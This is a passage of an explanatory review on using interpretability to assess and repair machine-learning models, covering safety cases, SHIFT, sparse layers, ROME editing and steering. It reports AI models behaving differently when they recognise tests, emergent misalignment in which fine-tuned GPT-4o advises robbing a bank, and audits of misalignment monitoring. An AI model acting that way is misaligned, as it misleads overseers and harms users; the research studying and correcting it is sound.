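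Being able to read and edit the actual rule doesn't guarantee a safe repair either. When Hsiao and colleagues changed their earthquake model to agree with physics, it got more of the test sites wrong.

For images and text, there is rarely a transparent model that performs as well as an opaque one. Mohseni and colleagues suggest dividing a large task among smaller models with narrower tasks. The retinal system that Ward and Habli describe is split into two networks in this way, so doctors can catch errors in the tissue map that the first network passes to the second.

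These replies justify using explanations to look for faults. They don't establish how the repaired network behaves on rare inputs, because tests on new patients may not include the combination on which it fails. Mohseni and colleagues found that designers mainly used interpretability to improve a network's structure and training, and seldom to support a safety assessment. For example, one method showed that a steering network had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. That should reassure its designers, but nobody has shown that such methods reveal everything a network responds to.

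### Whether testing is enough

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that people can trust a model without interpretability, as long as they can run it on any input they choose. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse often after getting a pacemaker, and gradually learn to trust the device.

Shen's argument depends on stating exactly what people are trusting the model to do. A "trust contract" specifies the cases the model will meet, how to measure its behaviour on them, and what result counts as success. For the ventilator model, a contract might cover next year's patients at one hospital and require that the model wrongly call fewer than 2% of them ready. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

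P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

The evidence can include test results from other hospitals and mathematical proofs about the model. The contract covers only the model's behaviour, so Shen concludes that someone who can run the model at will can gather the evidence they need. Interpretability alone would not be enough, because a person may understand how a model works without knowing how well it performs on the cases in the contract.

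The maximum deviation supports part of this conclusion. Engineers can calculate it from an additive model's curves alone, but they still need data from patients to check whether the predictions are right.

Testing alone can rarely provide sufficient evidence that a model is safe, because the number of tests is limited. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. The result applies only to conditions like those tested. A limit calculated from the model's structure doesn't depend on the number of tests, and it covers cases too rare to appear in any of them.

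People may also be unable to write the contract, for the reasons Doshi-Velez and Kim give for wanting explanations. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when a contract is incomplete, and that it can save data, but prefers to work harder on defining the contract. That is good advice when it is feasible, but the pneumonia team had no reason to write a contract about asthmatics whom hospitals send home until someone noticed the asthma rule. Even then, the team could not test the rule without sending some of those patients home.

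Shen treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. This still holds for a language model that recognises tests, because a test and a real request are different inputs, but testing such a model is much less informative. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour only after researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested. Someone who could only run the model could have found this behaviour only with tests that the model could not distinguish from real use.

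Interpretability can reduce safety if developers give up too much performance for it. Shen notes that a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one, and that people given an explanation then have to decide whether to trust it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), on a deep learning tool for sepsis, challenges the assumption that doctors have the technical knowledge to examine and debug a model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) concludes that the benefits of explainability have yet to be proven in practice, and that developers can make a model reliable without it.

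### What regulators and assessors accept

Maximum deviation would fit into an existing procedure for regulating medical devices. Wei and colleagues explained in 2022 that when a manufacturer changes an approved device that uses machine learning, the US Food and Drug Administration requires either a new approval or evidence of "substantial equivalence" to an approved device. They propose a small maximum deviation from the approved version as part of that evidence. A regulator could check this use of interpretability with a calculation, but would be judging how similar the outputs are, not whether anyone can read the model.

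*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) did not settle how far the law requires explainability, but reported broad agreement that transparency is important for safety. Much of that transparency is information about data and testing, such as how the model performs in different groups of patients and how uncertain its predictions are. The survey advised great care with saliency maps and similar explanations. Manufacturers who want to build a full safety case can use the British National Health Service's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which covers how to use AMLAS.

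Mohseni and colleagues cite a European Union Aviation Safety Agency report on assuring the design of neural networks in aviation. They also cite an analysis of car software that found about 40% of established software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. They describe a wider mismatch between learned models and engineering standards, which expect engineers to trace each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. In a neural network, no one can point to the parameters that fulfil a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians". Interpretability research is partly an attempt to restore this traceability, but Mohseni and colleagues say nobody has proved that its methods are complete enough.

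Developers of large language models now write documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Evidence from a model's internals would most naturally belong in the alignment assessment. Other claims cover hidden capabilities and whether monitoring would prevent a catastrophe. As a limitation, Anthropic notes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

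METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so interpretability was not decisive in their conclusion. That reason will also weaken as models become more capable.

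Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

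The reviewers' doubt about detection had come up before, in METR's (2026) March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with the company mainly about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment, meaning how reliably the assessment would find misalignment if it were there. The same doubt applies when an interpretability tool finds no problem. For that result to count as evidence of safety, developers would have to show how often the tool finds faults that researchers have implanted. Sparse autoencoders helped little in *AuditBench*, a test of this kind.

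## Repairing a classifier by removing what it should not use

Developers usually repair a neural network with better examples, because they cannot delete a single term from it the way doctors could delete asthma from the pneumonia model. If a classifier of professions has learned that nurses are women, its developers can add male nurses to the training data. But if they only have data on female nurses and male professors, a network that recognises gender gets every training label right. The labels then cannot distinguish it from a network that recognises profession, as the developers intended.

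Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a repair for this situation. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Their classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

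### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the circuit. A program estimates how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change without each feature from the model's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and keeps the features with a large effect. Here it kept 67.
2. Judge each feature. A person reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly, checks which words it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
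3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting their strengths to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the probe on the same one-sided biographies, using activations from the model with those features switched off.

For a biography x with the correct label y, the effect in the first step is

effect of feature i = m(x, with fᵢ = 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −ln C(y | x)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength and C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If this probability is 0.9 with the feature and 0.6 without it, the effect is about 0.41. The program estimates these effects with integrated gradients, using ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

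The person repairing the classifier doesn't need to have biographies of male nurses or to know beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas most other repairs require one or the other.

The table gives the results on the balanced set, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% there. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

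| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Ablating neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

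Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method in which the probe's only input is how closely a biography matches a list of named concepts. Two of the other rows give results for a program that picks the 55 neurons or features most responsible for recognising gender. The program needs the balanced labels, which developers in this situation would not have. Training on those labels gives a practical upper limit, and SHIFT with retraining came close to it.

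Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also give the accuracy on the combinations that the classifier had seen in training and on those it had not:

seen = profession + gender − 50

unseen = profession − gender + 50

Before the repair, the classifier correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT with retraining, the figures were 95.1% and 91.1%. Developers who tested the repair only on data like their training data would have seen accuracy fall by about four points and might have rejected it.

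The method depended on features that people could understand. On a scale from 0 to 100, crowdworkers rated the interpretability of the most influential features for this task at 81.5 on average, compared with 36.0 for neurons. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons but gave up because they could not tell which ones were relevant.

Ablation can also remove something the classifier needs. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, ablation alone raised accuracy on the worst group from 18.2% to only 50.0%. Retraining then raised it to 92.9% without making the classifier rely on gender again.

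### How much the sparse autoencoders contributed

A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the biographies are too simple to show that SHIFT is useful. Ablating ten features at the start of the model, where each word is still represented separately, gave 85.6% accuracy on professions and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result of ablating all 55.

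The post also describes a repair that does not use an SAE. Pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the training biographies, and an ordinary probe was then trained on an early layer. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. This is as good as SHIFT with retraining, but the same approach reached only 86.5% accuracy on the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

Someone has to suspect gender before they can delete the gendered words. SHIFT could still be useful for signals that nobody suspects, but these biographies are a weak test of that, because anyone who listed the words that best separate the two professions in the training data would probably find "she" near the top.

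Another limit is that an SAE may have no feature for the thing that needs removing. The SAEs in the original experiment missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) therefore trained the SAEs further on eight million tokens (words or parts of words) of text that a search program had selected for its similarity to five of the biographies. Without retraining the classifier, accuracy on the worst group was 88.5% with these specialised SAEs and 76.0% with the ordinary ones. With retraining, the difference almost disappeared (89.5% against 89.0%).

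The comparison may not be fair. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose which features to ablate, and tried ablating up to 200 features to find the best number. Their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got using human judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how Muhamed and colleagues chose the features.

A second experiment shows more clearly why missing features matter. When Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of the features in the ordinary SAEs, the repaired classifier still matched gender 68.2% of the time, and retraining did not help. Specialised SAEs of the same size reduced this to 52.2%.

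Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs, with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the human judge. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced labels − accuracy before)

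For SHIFT without retraining, the table above gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The language model often missed connections between features and concepts. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the researchers had adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they labelled themselves.

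Scores with and without the judge were strongly correlated (0.81), so the benchmark also has a faster version that chooses the features using labels for the spurious signal. SAE developers still use the benchmark, and *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to compare training methods. But when gender labels replace the judge, the benchmark no longer tests whether anyone could notice an unexpected signal.

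*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also relies on such labels. It ablates features that are on average more active in images with the spurious signal than in images without it. In the one-sided biographies, this rule would pick out features for nursing along with features for women, because the two groups it compares would be the two professions.

A model can still recognise a demographic group after a stereotype about that group is removed. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma 2 9B by ablating SAE features, and the model recognised demographic groups from names as accurately as before. They chose these features by their effect on the output, but choosing features by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

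A repair may also stop working when the SAE is replaced. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same image model from different random starting values and matched each feature in one SAE with the most similar feature in the other. Removing either of two matched features changed the model's output in nearly the same way for only 12% to 70% of the matches, depending on the model, layer and number of features. A developer who replaces the SAE therefore has to choose the features again and repeat the tests.

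### A final layer that people can inspect

SHIFT adds readable features to a finished network. Developers can also simplify the part of the network that makes the decision, which in most classifiers is the last layer. This layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations. A standard ImageNet classifier uses 2,048 activations for every class, too many for a person to check.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of the network and replaced this layer with one in which most weights are zero. They used the elastic net, a standard statistical method. In its simplest form, it chooses the weights β that minimise

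(1/2N) · Σ (yᵢ − β₀ − β · aᵢ)² + λ · [½(1 − α) · Σ βⱼ² + α · Σ |βⱼ|]

Here aᵢ is the list of activations for example i, yᵢ is the correct output, N is the number of examples and β₀ is a constant. The penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. The setting α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the squared and absolute sizes of the weights.

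With 20 to 30 internal features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. It fell further on a dataset of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%. A classifier that detects insulting comments improved from 72.7% to 77.1%.

A person who inspected only the largest weights of the full layer would miss much of what it does. On ImageNet, that layer was 58.5% accurate with only the ten most important features for each class, and 55.2% accurate with all the features except those ten. The sparse layer was 69.8% accurate with its top ten features and 10.8% accurate with the rest.

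Wong and colleagues also tested whether people understood the result. They showed participants five features that the network used for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original. Guessing would give 33%.

Inspecting a sparse layer also exposed a failed repair. Other researchers had retrained a toxic-comment classifier because it treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version of the retrained model, those words had become evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse version had correctly labelled toxic, which led it to label 74% of them harmless. The retrained model with its original layer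 did the same for 62%, so the fault did not come only from the sparse layer.

For more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. In about 70% of these cases, people who did not know the classes could see in the picture what the feature responds to. But correct answers may depend on the same feature, so developers would need to test the edited network on other pictures before permanently deleting the feature.

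### Correcting a predicted concept

In a concept bottleneck model, like the bird classifier that Konforti and colleagues used to group mistakes, the answer depends only on the predicted concepts. If a doctor sees that the model has misjudged a concept, the doctor can enter the right value and the model recalculates its answer. Suppose the model's score for arthritis severity includes 0.5 times its rating of joint narrowing. If the doctor corrects that rating from 0 to 2, the predicted severity rises by 1.

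In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained models to predict ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, from knee X-rays and then use those concepts to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. The best of these models had a root mean square error of about 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so predicting the concepts first did not make them less accurate. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took those values from existing records, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would choose which concepts to check in a busy clinic.

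Correcting a concept fixes only one prediction. The model may make the same mistake on the next patient unless developers also retrain the part that predicts the concept.

The concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest. A model usually gives each concept a decimal value, and the network may learn to encode other information in small differences in that value. For example, it could rate the narrowing of a joint at 0.62 when the X-ray has a hospital tag and 0.64 when it doesn't. The second part of the model could learn to use that difference, even though the two ratings would look almost identical to a doctor.

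Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". It did better than chance even on digits that were neither fours nor fives. Leakage undermines repair because deleting an irrelevant concept doesn't remove information about it from the other concepts. Correcting a concept can also make the answer worse if the old value contained useful information about the rest of the image. Restricting each concept to yes or no limits the extra information it can carry, but may reduce accuracy.

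### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Developers with even a few counterexamples can use a simpler method, deep feature reweighting. They leave most of the network unchanged and train a new final layer on a small set in which every combination of class and spurious signal is equally common. For the biographies, this set would contain equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors. The developers don't have to interpret any features, but they need to know that gender is the problem and have it labelled for each biography in the set.

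Retraining the last layer works if the network has already learned to recognise the right signal and that layer merely gives too much weight to the wrong one. Earlier researchers had found that it helped even when the retraining data was not balanced across groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Their experiments did not support their first explanation, that features look different on data the network has not trained on. Retraining gave a large improvement when the new data had a better balance of groups than the training data, and none when the balance was the same.

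Some versions avoid group labels by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong, since many of these come from the rare groups. Hill and colleagues found that these versions also work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. They would not help with the one-sided biographies, because a network that recognises gender makes almost no mistakes on them.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) improves on deep feature reweighting for images by also retraining the step that combines features from different parts of the picture. This step can then learn to ignore the background before the features reach the final layer. The method outperformed deep feature reweighting on every type of network tested, but the two performed about equally when the spurious signal covered exactly the same area as the object.

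The size of the smallest group limits all these methods. If a hospital has 5,000 biographies but only ten male nurses, a balanced set can contain at most 40 people, ten from each of four groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that so few examples do not represent the variety within a group, and that the problem gets worse with several spurious signals. Two classes and three yes-or-no signals make 16 groups, and each needs enough examples.

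### When counterexamples are rare or missing

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods for repairing image classifiers when there was little data and very few counterexamples. Two of them, deep feature reweighting and Group DRO, did not use explanations. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its error on whichever group does worst. The three methods that used explanations generally did better.

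One of the explanation-based methods removes a direction from the activations, much as SHIFT removes features. It uses labelled images to find the direction v that stands for the spurious signal, such as a watermark, and then replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Here v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the watermark. Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell which images had the watermark. If v overlaps with the direction for a useful feature, such as a smile, the repair damages that feature too. Another method retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to v.

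Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best most consistently, creates the missing examples. A program alters a photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, say from "not smiling" to "smiling". An expert then checks whether the person is now smiling. If so, the program discards the altered photograph. If only the watermark has changed, the altered photograph goes into the training data with its original label, and the developers retrain the classifier. Bender helped to invent this method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

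The expert does not have to know about the watermark in advance, and the method can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples, whereas deep feature reweighting and Group DRO need examples from every group. Someone still has to judge many altered images, although in experiments a network without the fault can take the expert's place. The method also depends on a program that can alter images realistically.

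Delzer and Bender also tried clustering heat maps to automatically generate the group labels that some methods need. This often failed when the signals were complex or one group was very small. They also had trouble choosing the best settings for a repair because the validation data contained so few counterexamples.

SHIFT has the same difficulty with testing. Marks and colleagues used balanced biographies to show that it had worked, which developers with no biographies of male nurses could not have done. If those developers found 50, they could measure the repaired classifier's accuracy on male nurses with a standard error of about four percentage points. They could also retrain the last layer on some of the 50, and might then not need SHIFT.

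Interpretation has a clearer advantage when people cannot produce reliable counterexamples. Marks and colleagues are concerned about language models that learn from human approval on tasks that people find hard to judge. If graders approve every answer that looks correct, their labels cannot separate correct answers from those that only look correct, and more labels from the same graders would not help. A person who could read the model's features might see which kind of answer it had learned to produce. The forum post on SHIFT proposes ablating irrelevant features in the models that score answers during training, to test whether the resulting language models flatter users less. Its author knew of no one who had tried this.

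## Correcting facts and behaviour in language models

A classifier chooses between a few answers, so its developers can check a repair on each of them. A language model can write almost anything, and correcting one answer may change thousands of others. Suppose a model tells people that a museum closes on Mondays, when it actually closes on Tuesdays. An effective correction passes four tests:

1. It fixes the case. When someone asks which day the museum closes, the model answers "Tuesday".
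2. It carries over to related cases. The model also gets the answer right when the question has different wording, and it stops recommending Tuesday visits.
3. It leaves the rest unchanged. The model gives the same closing days for other museums, and it reasons and writes as well as before.
4. It lasts. The correction survives further training and unusual instructions from users.

Developers can already correct a model in two simple ways, by putting the right answer in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Five of the studies below compare a correction that uses the model's internals with a simpler method. The internal method did better in two of them.

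### Editing one fact in the weights

The best-known method for changing a single fact is ROME (rank-one model editing), from 2022. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a technique called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It should continue with "Seattle".
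2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation contributes to recalling the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position in the text separately.

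Meng and colleagues therefore treated the feedforward part as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for the subject, and multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives another list, the value, which carries what the model knows about that subject. To insert a new fact, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the subject's key, averaged over several texts that end with its name. A search finds the value v* that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible. C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row.

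The formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other key k, the output becomes

Ŵk = Wk + s · (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For the edited subject, s is 1 and the output is exactly v*. For a subject with an unrelated key, s is close to 0 and the output barely changes. A subject with s = 0.2 would receive a fifth of the change intended for the edited subject.

Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, so that they would not count an answer the model already gave as a successful edit. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, did so when the prompt was rephrased, and still gave the right answer a higher probability for similar subjects.

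| Method | Edited fact | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning fixed the case, but without a limit the new answer spread to similar subjects, and with a limit it often failed to carry over to new wording. ROME did well with both similar subjects and new wording.

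ROME's edits carry over only narrowly. Editing the fact "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the answer to "What is Seattle's iconic landmark?", which needs a separate edit. The model may also invent details to match the new fact. After the edit about Pierre Curie, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

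These scores describe a model with one edit, and Meng and colleagues did not intend ROME for large numbers of edits. Each edit slightly disturbs the output for every key that overlaps with its own. If 1,000 edits each moved an unrelated output by the same small amount in a random direction, the total shift would be about √1,000, or 32, times as large as the shift from one edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested long sequences of edits in 2024 and found that models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost general ability, then deteriorated abruptly. An edit can therefore pass the first three tests when developers make it and later fail the fourth because of the edits that follow.

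### Whether the location matters

ROME seemed to show that locating a fact in a model helps people edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits. If locating a fact helps, edits should work best in the layers where tracing places it.

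They measured success by how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p, the probability of the new answer, from 2% to 97% scores about 0.97. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between this score and the tracing result was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

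Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. The average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got the same result when they scored rephrased questions and similar subjects, and when they used fine-tuning instead of ROME. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location should matter more. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

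They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, which weakens a common argument in interpretability research.

Tracing helped set ROME's default layer for GPT-J, which came from results averaged over many facts, but developers don't need to repeat it for each correction. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether such methods can edit a model's moral judgements, skipped tracing and used the default layer in a standard software package. ROME's advantage over fine-tuning seems to come much more from its precise way of writing to a layer than from locating a particular fact.

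### Steering against prompting

Developers can steer a model away from unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users, by adjusting its internal features, since most such behaviour is not a single fact they can overwrite. Alternatively, they can ask the model to behave differently.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these approaches on two sizes of Gemma 2. The model had to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while bringing in a chosen concept, such as baseball. Another model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

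3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero in any rating makes the overall score zero. Steering that forces baseball into every line at the expense of grammar therefore scores badly. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to SAEs because the features had poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts by topic. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They kept the 50 best matches that also measurably affected the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

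With these features, steering did nearly as well as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Steering still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features partly for their effect on the output, so their result shows that some features work well for steering, but a developer who needs to correct a particular behaviour may find that none of those features matches it.

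A feature's label alone is a poor guide to whether the feature will steer a model's answers. Its connections to later features can help, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic illustrate with two features that both seemed to stand for the colour green. When they asked a Claude model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes, and suppressing it did change the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

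They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to steer the answer. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and the feature's connections to later features. That is still far from perfect, so developers have to try each feature.

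### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Steering looks more promising when one internal change affects many behaviours. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

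To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to misbehave.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.

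Ten features passed both experiments. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. These features suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that playing a bad one is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice. The character then affects the model's other answers.

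Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers could reduce this rate by weakening the features for bad characters, or by strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed. The table shows results of the second approach for models trained on bad medical advice.

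| Model | Strengthened feature | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Describing its role as an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The repairs usually also worked on models trained on other kinds of bad advice, though models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. The repairs did not make the models' answers more coherent. The features that had increased most during fine-tuning were not the best ones for steering, and some features that reliably caused misbehaviour could not be used to correct it. Of the 126 candidate features that the researchers chose by reading labels, 25 could cause misbehaviour.

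Reading the labels still helped identify features that cause misbehaviour. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues tested 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most. At their best settings, the random features caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for those chosen by label. The researchers report no similar control for the repairs.

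Steering corrects a model only while it is applied, so the misbehaviour returns if someone copies the fine-tuned weights and runs them without it. Fine-tuning on good examples changes the weights themselves, and OpenAI's team found that it takes very little training. They trained their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

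The model repaired with health advice was more likely than the other to keep writing insecure code, the original fault, even though its broader misbehaviour had nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI note that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. In this case, the SAE helped explain the problem, but the developers could have fixed it without one.

### Preventing the fault during training

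Developers may prefer to stop a fault from forming. One way to do this uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, a program can extract the vector for a trait from a description in words. For "evil", the model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

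e = (average with the evil prompt) − (average with the helpful prompt)

Subtracting e while the model runs suppresses the trait. Preventive steering instead adds e during training. Suppose bad examples would push the model two units in the evil direction. If the developers add those two units, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights to produce that shift. The developers stop adding e after training, and the trait should be absent.

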